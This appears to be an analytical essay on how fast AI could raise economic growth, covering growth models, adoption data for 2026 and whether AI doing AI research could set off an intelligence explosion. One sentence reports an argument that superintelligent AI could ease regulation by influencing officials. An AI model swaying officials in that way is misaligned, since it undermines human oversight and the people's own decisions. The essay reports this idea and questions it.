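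The first three assumptions account for most of the difference in output. The productivity gain from AI is approximately labour's share of income, times the share of work AI can affect, times the share of that work for which people use it, times the gain on each piece of work. For the substantial scenario that is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent (the model expresses a 57 percent gain as 0.45, the natural logarithm of 1.57). The same calculation gives 0.7 percent for the modest scenario and 14 percent for the extreme one. If people in the extreme scenario used AI for only 20 percent of the work it could affect, as in the modest one, the gain would be about 5 percent, even though the AI would be just as capable.

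Capital accounts for much of the rest. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of paid human work, or 18 percent of the economy's tasks by value. With those numbers, the simple bottleneck formula gives an output gain of about 11 percent. The full model gives 32 percent, chiefly because the economy ends up with 56 percent more capital than it would have without AI. When Korinek and colleagues make capital respond a third as strongly, the gain falls to 21 percent and the average wage is 9 percent lower than it would be without AI.

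The remaining assumptions determine who gains and who loses. Replacing workers without creating new tasks for them moves income from wages to the owners of capital. Unemployment rises when workers are slow to change jobs or wages are slow to adjust. If wages in the extreme scenario adjusted at once, overall unemployment would be only 3.1 percent, but cognitive workers' pay would be 42 percent lower than without AI.

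In the extreme scenario, bottlenecks alone don't keep growth slow. σ is 0.5 and people still do all physical work and half of cognitive work, yet growth reaches 15 percent because AI takes over its share so quickly. The scenario also leaves out forces that could speed growth further. Korinek and colleagues exclude rapid advances in robotics and any feedback from research to AI itself, and they stop at 2030 largely because of robotics. They call their estimate of the effect of faster research a likely lower bound.

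A survey in the same paper suggests that people's expectations about AI may imply more growth than they realise. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it, how much time it would save and whether it would replace workers. When they put the answers of the 3,259 people who had answered every item into the model, the median growth rate for 2030 was 5.3 percent. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the public's median forecast was 3.5 percent, even under the rapid path. The comparison is only suggestive, because the first figure is growth in a single year and the second is an average over 2025–29.

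### Why Acemoglu's estimate is so low

Daron Acemoglu's estimate is probably the one sceptics of rapid growth cite most. According to Jones and Tonetti, he expects AI to raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade. As in the calculation above, he multiplies AI's cost savings on each task by that task's share of spending, then adds up the results. The total gain over ten years would be 1 percent if, for example, AI did 5 or 6 percent of paid human work and made that work 35 percent more productive. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and got 0.7 percentage points a year, or about 7 percent over the decade.

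Neither figure is evidence that bottlenecks would restrain highly capable AI. The multiplication does not include the elasticity σ, and Acemoglu's total is small because the amounts he multiplies are small.

### Growth over decades

Jones and Tonetti look further ahead, but first estimate how much of past American growth came from automation. They find that in private business since 1950, machines improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. The gain from automation came mostly from shifting more and more tasks to the faster-improving machines. Had businesses automated nothing new after 1950, they would have lost at least 87 percent of the productivity growth that followed.

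They then assume that automation speeds itself up, because more automation produces more ideas, which improve machines and make it worth automating more tasks. If machines keep improving at the pace of private business, growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent above the old trend. For the first 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether people keep the last few percent of tasks forever. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and comes close to 10 percent by 2040. Unless some tasks always need a person, the equations then produce infinite incomes before 2060, which is impossible, so they no longer describe a real economy at that point.

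The two futures differ only because machines improve at different speeds. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback with a number, Φ. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1, and if Φ is below 1 it settles at Φn/(1−Φ), where n is population growth, which they set at 1 percent a year. Φ is 0.95 in the slow calibration and 2.06 in the fast one. Even the slow calibration therefore approaches growth of 19 percent a year in the very long run, and it looks calm only because it takes so long to get there.

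The historical estimates behind these numbers are also fragile. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and judge when businesses automated them, a measurement they call "heroic." If businesses automated tasks at only half the rate ChatGPT reported, the estimated lead of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

The main disagreement is over which calibration suits highly capable AI. The slow one treats AI as a continuation of past trends, which is hard to reconcile with a scenario in which AI learns most cognitive work within a decade or two. The fast one starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent a year, which the American economy has not sustained since, so the break it describes did not begin on schedule. A blogger writing as Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), thinks even the fast path is too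 slow. In the version that Jones presented in mid-2026, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, but the blogger expects at least 30 percent because they think automation will come sooner than Jones allows. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks economists and AI optimists differ largely because economists treat weak links as a serious constraint. But someone who fully accepts the weak-links formula can still expect explosive growth if they think AI will soon take over the weak links.

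### The case for explosive growth

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that automating tasks slowly and steadily does not guarantee slow and steady growth. Suppose σ is 0.5 in the bottleneck formula and AI takes over 1 percent of tasks every year for a century, becoming 100 times as productive as people at each. After fifty years output has only doubled, an extra 1.4 percent a year. After ninety years it is 9 times its original level. Over the last ten years it grows about 27 percent a year to reach 100 times its original level, and it doubles in the final year. The last tasks matter most because they were limiting the output from all the others.

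Erdil and Besiroglu consider the objection that automation might take a long time. They answer that this requires a large gap between the computing power and data AI needs to start speeding up growth and the amount it needs to do every task. In their illustration, full automation multiplies output a hundredfold, which would take about 18 years at a steady 30 percent a year and about 94 years at 5 percent. A calm scenario in which AI eventually does all tasks therefore needs either a very long transition or a much smaller total gain.

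Once machines do every task, growth has a second source. Output then depends on the number and quality of machines, and people who save part of the output can build more machines without running short of workers. The yearly growth rate of capital is then the share of output that people invest times output per unit of capital, minus the rate of wear and tear. Jones and Tonetti use an investment share of 20 percent, capital worth 2.5 years of output and wear of 5 percent a year, which gives 0.20 ÷ 2.5 − 0.05, or 3 percent. If each unit of capital produced five times as much, the growth rate would be 35 percent. That fivefold increase would take about 17 years at the computer industry's rate of improvement, which is about 10 percent a year.

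GATE, a model published by the research organisation Epoch AI in 2025, links these steps together. More computing power lets AI do more tasks, which raises output, and investors decide how much of that output to put into more computing power. Korinek and colleagues name GATE as one of the benchmarks for their extreme scenario. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI in research and development, a model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues allows runaway growth even with bottlenecks, provided the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

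### The tasks that remain

The main objection to a bottleneck scenario is that capable AI would remove the bottleneck. In the first worked example, people do half the tasks and σ is 0.5. Once AI has made the other half nearly free, 99 percent of all spending goes to the tasks people do. Firms would then have a very strong incentive to automate the remaining tasks, and an AI that matches skilled people at engineering could design robots to do them.

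The formula can be used to calculate how much work AI must be unable to speed up for growth to stay slow. Suppose output would grow by 2 percent a year without AI, and a writer wants growth to stay below 5 percent for 25 years after AI has become extremely productive. Over that period, AI can then at most double output compared with what it would have been without AI. At σ = 0.5, this requires that about 48 percent of the economy's spending before AI was on work that AI cannot speed up. At σ = 0.3, the share is about 18 percent. If displaced workers move freely into the remaining jobs, the shares rise to roughly 70 and 60 percent.

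Physical work could limit growth for as long as robots lag far behind software. By Korinek and colleagues' figures, 38 percent of American workers have jobs outside the cognitive occupations. A writer who relies on this bottleneck has to say when robots will be able to do that work. The rapid path in the survey by Karger and colleagues already includes such robots, so people who forecast low growth under it need some other bottleneck.

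Energy and land are the inputs most often suggested as limits on growth. The closest evidence on energy in these models is Korinek and colleagues' test with scarcer capital, which cut the extreme scenario's gain from 32 to 21 percent, still a large gain. Over a longer period, AI and robots could help to build power stations. They can't build more land, but land takes only a small part of spending in rich countries. If 5 percent of spending went to something that AI could never increase, at σ = 0.5 output could still grow twentyfold before reaching the limit. Growing that much over twenty years would take growth of about 16 percent a year.

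Regulation could keep a large share of work from being automated. A government can require a doctor's signature on each prescription, or a human teacher in every classroom, however good the AI becomes. But the cost of keeping such a rule rises as everything else gets cheaper, and a country that drops it grows faster than neighbours that keep it. A scenario that relies on regulation to slow growth therefore needs a reason why voters and governments would keep these rules for decades.

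People's preference for human work is the other possible cause of slow growth that does not weaken as AI improves. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks likely to stay human for decades include running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Football fans want to watch people play, so a better robot player does not replace the human one. How much spending such preferences cover is unknown. People also pay human accountants, drivers and shop assistants today, but often don't care whether a human does the work. A parent who prefers a human tutor may choose an AI tutor if it costs a fiftieth as much.

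Once robots are good, the slow-growth scenario depends mostly on what people choose to forbid and what they choose to buy from one another. Those choices would have to cover roughly a fifth to two-thirds of the economy, depending on σ and on how easily workers move.

The weak links that slow growth can also make an economy more fragile. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that if every link is essential, someone who breaks one can do great damage, for example by using an AI with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. A scenario's author who uses weak links to explain slow growth therefore has a harder time explaining why no catastrophe occurs.

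## Why capable AI can be adopted slowly

Even without a bottleneck, firms may keep using people for work that AI could do cheaply and well. Slow adoption seems like a weaker constraint than a bottleneck, because any firm could decide tomorrow to use an AI that already exists.

AI researchers seem to expect a long delay between capable AI and full automation. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues summarise, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of human labour. That gap of 69 years was down from 104 a year earlier. The wording of such questions can move the answers by ten to fifteen years, so the exact size of the gap means little, but wording alone can't explain a gap this large.

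### Four stages

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion across the whole economy may require firms to reorganise and lawmakers to change the rules. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden advance in methods need not speed up the other three.

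Turning a method into a product is slow when mistakes have serious consequences. By playing against itself, the program AlphaZero learned in a few hours to play chess better than any human. Self-driving cars improved in a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and those drives supplied better data. This took more than two decades, because a crash is far more serious than a lost game and developers could expand the driving only a little in each round. Organisations also rely on knowledge that nobody has written down, so developers may have to repeat the loop in each industry, or even in each firm, and privacy rules can stop them from pooling what they learn.

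Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where errors do serious harm. With colleagues, they had earlier listed about 50 kinds of software that predict how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used statistical techniques that are decades old, and none used transformers, the design behind today's chatbots. They illustrate the reason with a tool from Epic, an American supplier of hospital software, for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors' existing suspicions of sepsis.

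Some delay in adoption would remain even if the AI were excellent, because showing that it is reliable takes many cases. If a system handles n cases without a serious error, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval). To show that the system makes a serious error in fewer than one case in 100,000, a hospital needs about 300,000 cases without one, which takes more than eight years at 100 cases a day. A better AI is more likely to pass this trial but cannot finish it sooner. A thousand hospitals could finish it together in three days if regulators let them all begin at once.

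### Electric motors and the J-curve

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the historical case of the slow electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share reached half roughly two decades later. Large gains in productivity appeared only in the 1920s.

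Early electrification saved factory owners little. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, the belts and the floor plan. The gains came when each machine had its own motor, because engineers could then arrange the machines in the order the work was done. This took new buildings, a different division of labour and new ways of hiring and training, which owners had to discover by experiment.

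Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) why official productivity figures can get worse before they improve. Suppose a firm with 100 workers makes 100 units a year. It buys AI and takes five workers off production for three years to redesign how everyone works. Measured output per worker falls by 5 percent because statisticians do not count the redesign as output. In the fourth year, the five return, the firm makes 115 units, and measured productivity jumps. A graph of measured productivity over time is shaped like a J. The economists estimate that by 2017, American productivity was about 16 percent higher than official figures showed because those figures left out this kind of investment that accompanied computers and software.

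If this pattern holds for AI, weak productivity figures in 2026 are not evidence for or against large gains later, since early figures would be weak whether or not the technology eventually proved worth the effort.

Electrification may also be the wrong comparison. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens argues that AI is more like search engines, social media and smartphones, which took off within years. AI needs no new buildings, and people can start using it in a browser. But these three technologies spread largely among consumers, and the slow part of electrification was reorganising work. A firm that lets AI handle its invoices still has to decide who approves payments and who is liable for a wrong one. It can make those decisions faster than it can build a factory, but nobody knows how much faster.

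### What the figures for 2026 measure

Figures for AI adoption in 2026 range from under 10 percent to nearly 90 percent, depending on who is surveyed and what counts as adoption. The US Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of American employers every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates the results, and *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) breaks them down by firm size. Inc. Russia reports data from Ramp, a business payments company. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveys executives in four countries. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes the yearly survey by the consultancy McKinsey, and *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (Nairametrics, 2026) covers a survey for the OECD.

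| What counts as adoption | Whom it covers | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | American employers (Kent Applied) | November 2025 | 17.3% |
| The same | The same | Early October 2026 | 24.6% |
| The same | Those with 250 or more employees (Willison) | Average of six surveys to early October 2026 | 40.7% |
| The firm paid for an AI product that month | Over 85,000 American firms in Ramp's data (Inc. Russia) | October 2026 | 56.8% |
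| The firm actively uses AI | Nearly 6,000 executives (Yotzov and colleagues) | Published February 2026 | 69% |
| The organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries (Benaich) | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% |
| The person uses generative AI for work every day | Nearly 70,000 adults in 62 countries (Nairametrics) | Published December 2026 | Under 10% |

The Census figure counts every firm equally, so it understates the share of people who work in firms that use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Staff also use AI without their employer deciding to adopt it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 percent of individuals used generative AI for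 work in November 2025.

Adoption looks slow when measured by how deeply firms use AI. Among the firms using AI in the Census working paper, 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions, two thirds used it only to assist people with their tasks, and 2 percent had cut jobs because of it. More than two thirds of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years, though on average the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three.

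Profits show a similar pattern. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) reports that 37 percent of survey respondents said AI had contributed anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes. That share had barely moved in a year, although eight in ten respondents said AI had made them personally more productive. However, the share doesn't measure the size of the contribution, so it would stay the same if a company's gain from AI grew from 1 percent of profits to 10 percent.

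Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). These programmers had already adopted AI, so their case is about reorganising work, and bottlenecks may explain much of the gap between coding and releases. In the bottleneck formula with σ at 0.5, a 180 percent gain in coding yields 30 percent more releases if coding is about 36 percent of the work behind a release. On that assumption, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56 percent. To get more, firms would have to change how they choose, test and approve software, as factory owners had to change their floor plans.

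The main evidence of fast adoption is AI companies' revenue. OpenAI's annualised revenue, roughly the latest month's multiplied by twelve, was 6 billion dollars in 2024 and more than 20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put it near 70 billion in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026). Reuters, also citing a source, reported in August that Anthropic's had passed 65 billion by the end of July. The two companies' combined revenue is roughly 0.1 percent of world output. Three more years of tripling would bring it to about 3 percent, large enough to show clearly in growth statistics.

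Ramp's chief economist estimates that about 1 percent of the firms in its data provide 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from all the firms in the data. In October 2026, the median firm spent 16 dollars per employee on AI, while the median firm in the top 1 percent spent about 10,200 dollars. Many of these heavy users are technology companies, financial firms and start-ups with venture capital. Other firms may eventually use AI as heavily, or these may be the few whose work suits today's AI. Use may be spreading beyond programmers, since customer support's share of the AI spending that Ramp could classify rose from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October.

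There may also be some signs of deeper AI use in the labour market. In their August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. This gap alone does not establish how much of it AI caused, and the researchers found no widespread displacement. Job cuts have also lagged behind employers' expectations. According to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32 percent of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's head count within a year, but 14 percent reported in 2026 that it had.

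### Could AI remove its own obstacles?

In their 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, members of the AI Futures Project argue that the most aggressive adopters set the pace of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious. A hospital needs meetings, a contract, technicians and training to adopt a sepsis tool, but a doctor can ask ChatGPT for a second opinion without any of these. The reply cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which use of AI among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in one year. Because AI is so general and in some ways like a person, a lawyer can consult it much as she would a paralegal.

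The Census data partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. The two found some of the slowest diffusion in health care, but 27.6 percent of health care businesses used AI in early October 2026, slightly above the average. That category includes child care, though, and a clinic that uses AI only to write its advertisements counts as a user. The 76 percent also covers any use, while Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with letting AI make decisions.

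The AI Futures Project also denies that AI must always learn slowly. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the two decades that self-driving cars needed reflect how inefficiently earlier AI learned from data. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person could pick up a firm's unwritten rules as a new employee does, by reading old messages, watching colleagues and asking questions. It would fit into a job designed for a human, so the firm would not have to reorganise first. This is probably the best reply to the comparison with electric motors, which could not adapt to a factory designed for steam.

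How much such an AI would speed up adoption depends on the obstacle. It could learn unwritten knowledge and do much of the work of reorganising, such as moving records between systems. It would still have to pass the 300,000-case trial, and it could not license itself to practise medicine. A teenager can get a driving licence after a short test because the law accepts a certain number of crashes from human drivers, but the public may not accept as many from a machine. The AI Futures Project replies that superintelligent AI could help cut the red tape, for example by influencing officials, but that assumes officials would let it.

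Competition may push firms to adopt AI even where managers are reluctant, but this also takes time. Suppose firms built around AI start with 1 percent of a market. If their sales grow 50 percent a year relative to everyone else's, they need about 11 years to win half the market. If their relative sales double each year, they need between six and seven. Competition puts less pressure on courts, state schools and public hospitals, which rarely lose users to a rival. It can also reward caution. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Waymo, which tested its self-driving cars conservatively, outlasted the more aggressive Cruise, whose licence regulators revoked, and Uber, which had to sell its self-driving unit.

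The AI Futures Project argues that these delays matter little if a few organisations adopt AI quickly, namely the AI laboratories, the government and the military. The laboratories face little regulation of their own use and know the technology best, so they can put each new model to work almost at once. This is a strong objection to relying on slow adoption to prevent a catastrophe. Unless the laboratories' use of AI makes AI itself improve much faster, the argument is weaker as a case for explosive growth, because most output comes from other firms.

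### Telling slow adoption from the start of a fast one

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. On the simplest such curve, the odds of use (the share of users divided by the share of non-users) grow by a constant factor each year. Between mid-November 2025 and early October 2026, the odds that an American firm used AI rose from 0.21 to 0.33, which is a factor of about 1.65 a year. If that continued, half of all firms would use AI by the end of 2028 and 90 percent by 2033. The odds for electric motors grew by an average factor of only 1.16 a year as their share of factory power rose from 5 percent to half over twenty years.

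This comparison overstates AI adoption relative to electric motors, because a firm counts as an AI user after one employee has tried it on one task, while the figures for motors measure the share of power they supplied. The nearest equivalent for AI is the share of working hours in which people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate of between 0.5 and 3.5 percent for the United States in August 2024. The economists' forecasts of that share in the survey by Karger and colleagues imply a factor of about 1.09 a year between 2030 and 2050, whether or not they assume the rapid path. So even with AI that can run companies, the economists expected its use at work to spread more slowly after 2030 than electric motors did. If its use at work instead spread as fast as firms are now adopting AI, the share of hours would rise from 10 to 50 percent in between four and five years. An author who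 relies on slow adoption should say which of these paths the scenario follows, because a few years of data on hours would be enough to distinguish them.

A second sign would be that organisations adopt newer abilities faster. Researchers could measure the time between AI first doing a task as reliably and cheaply as a professional and AI doing half of that work. This delay should be about the same for tasks AI mastered in 2023 and in 2026 if organisations set the pace, but should shrink with each generation of models if AI removes its own obstacles. Falling prices could also shorten the delay, so researchers would have to compare tasks with similar savings.

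The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, which gives an earlier signal. Managers presumably allow for the obstacles they know about, so if adoption repeatedly exceeded their forecasts, that would suggest something was removing those obstacles. TechInformed reports that, in a US Bureau of Economic Analysis comparison, firms were too optimistic in 2023 but almost exactly right in late 2025, when just over 20 percent expected to use AI and just over 21 percent did six months later. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20 and 23 percent of firms questioned from December 2025 to May 2026 expected to be using AI within six months. By early October, 24.6 percent were. That difference is small, and later ones will be harder to interpret because the Bureau has since replaced "artificial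 intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question, under an executive order. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share of firms answering "do not know" then rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent.

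## Why AI that does AI research need not set off an explosion

Slow adoption elsewhere does little to hold back the AI laboratories, which can use each new model to help build the next one. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good concluded that once a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion", meaning a feedback loop in which AI improves AI at an accelerating pace. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, think "unquestionably" is too strong, because the loop can also fade as research advances and gets harder. They roughly estimate that the loop in 2026 is still too weak to keep accelerating by itself.

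### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

This loop improves the efficiency of AI software, S. If S doubles, a laboratory needs half as much computing power to get the same ability. If AI does all the research, the laboratory can then run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. But the next improvement is harder to find, because earlier researchers have already made the easiest ones. Progress speeds up only if the extra researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty.

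Cunningham and colleagues build on Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation, in which S improves at a rate proportional to R^λ × S^(1−β). R is research effort, and λ is the return to additional effort. At λ = 1, doubling effort doubles the rate of improvement, while at lower values researchers partly duplicate one another's work. β measures how much harder ideas become to find as S rises. At β = 1, a team of fixed size that raised S by 10 percent a year will raise it by only 5 percent a year after S has doubled. If effort grows in proportion to S, the rate of improvement is proportional to S^(1+λ−β), and each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

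With β = 1 and λ = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last, so growth slows even though AI does all the research. λ can be above 1 if better software makes AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous. With λ = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If the first doubling then takes six months, the doubling times add up to about 46 months, at which point S becomes infinite.

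No real quantity becomes infinite, so λ or β must change at some point. Some parts of AI training can only improve so much. For example, a program that already gets half the possible work out of a chip can at most double its efficiency. AI may also improve one part of training and not another. If training consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them free, the total cost only halves. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts that stall once the part AI hasn't improved makes up most of the cost.

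A spurt can still be very large. In the example with λ = 1.2, S has grown a thousandfold after 35 months and a millionfold after 43. The writer of a calm scenario therefore has to explain why the ceiling is low enough to stop the spurt early, not just why one must exist.

Fast progress does not by itself show that AI self-improvement is accelerating. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, like that of an epidemic. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI, and below 1 its effects die away. In the paper's simplest model, more productive researchers speed up progress without changing this number. The number also does not have to pass 1 at any particular level of AI ability, so a scenario could include very capable AI and a reproduction number below 1.

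### Computing power for experiments

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90 percent of OpenAI's computing for research and development went to experiments and 10 percent to the final training of models. With ten times as many AI researchers and the same number of chips, a laboratory would mostly add to its backlog of untested ideas.

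If more thinking cannot replace experiments, the loop slows even when λ exceeds β. Suppose that thinking and experiments each supply half of research effort and combine as in the bottleneck formula, with σ = 0.5. However many AI researchers the laboratory runs, research effort can then at most double unless the laboratory gets more chips for experiments. The table shows how many months each doubling of S takes if β = 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

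| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.7 | 6 | 7.4 | 9.1 | 11.2 |
| λ = 1.2 | 6 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| λ = 1.2, fixed computing for experiments | 6 | 9.1 | 15.4 | 28.1 |

If the laboratory instead tripled its computing for experiments every year, progress would settle at a steady rate of about 3.7-fold a year (3^1.2), limited by the supply of chips.

Nobody knows how far thinking can replace experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from changes in the relative cost of researchers and computing, but their results were inconclusive. AI systems doing research might choose better experiments or learn more from small ones. However, Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate that software efficiency in the main phase of training has improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some improvements therefore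 seem to help only large models, which need more chips to train. But laboratories may have found those improvements only because they were building large models, and might find other kinds if chips ran short.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an accidental test of whether chips or ideas are scarcer. In August 2026, new security rules restricted work on Astra, the company's most advanced model. Within a week, the chips allocated to Astra experiments fell by 59 percent, but researchers made up about 85 percent of the fall by moving other experiments onto the free chips. If ideas had been the scarce input, many of those chips would probably have stood idle.

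Better AI can ease this constraint by earning revenue that pays for more chips. The world's AI computing capacity has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues show that such revenue loops add to the software loop, so progress could accelerate even if the software loop is too weak on its own. But they have not yet estimated how strong the revenue loops are, and they expect those that run through the whole economy to be slower. Local opposition can also interrupt these loops, and in the first three months of 2026 it led companies to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects.

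### How strong the loop is now

Researchers have not measured λ and β separately with any confidence, but they can estimate the ratio λ/β from history. If software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, the ratio is the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have tripled every year, which gives a ratio of 1. If AI did all the research, a ratio of 1 would put the loop exactly on the boundary between speeding up and fading.

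People and experiments still supply much of the research effort, however, so the researchers ask how much that effort grows as AI improves. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. In past data, each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. With a ratio of 1, research effort would also have to double over those 4.5 points, or grow roughly 15 percent per point, to keep progress at the same pace.

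The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when studies did not clearly show that AI made programmers any more productive. Anthropic's technical staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which would give the loop about 0.6 of the strength it needs. If β is 1 and the laboratory gets no more chips or staff, each doubling of efficiency would then take about a third longer than the last. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain would mean about 4 percent per point.

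This result depends heavily on how fast software efficiency has been improving. The table shows the threshold recalculated for four of the published estimates, assuming that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | λ/β | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
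| 3-fold (used by Cunningham and colleagues) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 2.1 | 7% |

At the top estimate, the loop would already be accelerating if staff were four times as productive, but not if they were twice as productive. The average over 16 points may hide a recent change. If productivity barely moved at first and then doubled over the latest four or five points, the loop would be close to the 15 percent threshold now. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing and don't rule out an acceleration in the near future. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call these estimates "very loose". They also find that the evidence for each possible bottleneck is not overwhelming.

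Forecasters give acceleration a modest chance. In an August 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth of effective computing (chips multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that AI could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, because progress could slow down even if AI did all the research.

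### What the laboratories reported in 2026

AI has been helping to build AI for years. Understanding AI's *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* (2024) counted more than 30 places where Meta had used its own models to filter or write training data for Llama 3.1. The credited team grew from around 170 people for Llama 2 to 736 for Llama 3.1. The essay suggested that within a few years AI might write 80 to 95 percent of the code for its successors without causing a sudden jump in productivity. Claude now writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adopts, with no clear jump so far. One reader replied that self-improvement matters most once AI has removed the last few human bottlenecks, and there is not yet enough evidence to settle whether that is right.

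Anthropic measures how much of its research and development AI does on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 4, called "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, and that no area had reached level 5. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even if the ratings are accurate, they measure who does the work, not how quickly knowledge advances.

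Anthropic is more cautious about the pace itself. The company wrote in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). That seems to conflict with an estimate by Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR. Anthropic reports that its staff now merge eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24, and Kwa calculates that if this code is as good and as concise as before, AI has more than doubled each researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with him. Both claims could still be true, because researchers' output is only one input to research. If thinking and experiments each supply half of research effort, as in the earlier example, doubling the thinking raises effort by only a third.

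OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, and the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI does not claim that this came close to quadrupling total research effort, as it would have if a day of agent work equalled a day of human work. People stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects the tasks that AI does worst to take up more of researchers' time, and says that computing power may limit progress more as other obstacles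 shrink.

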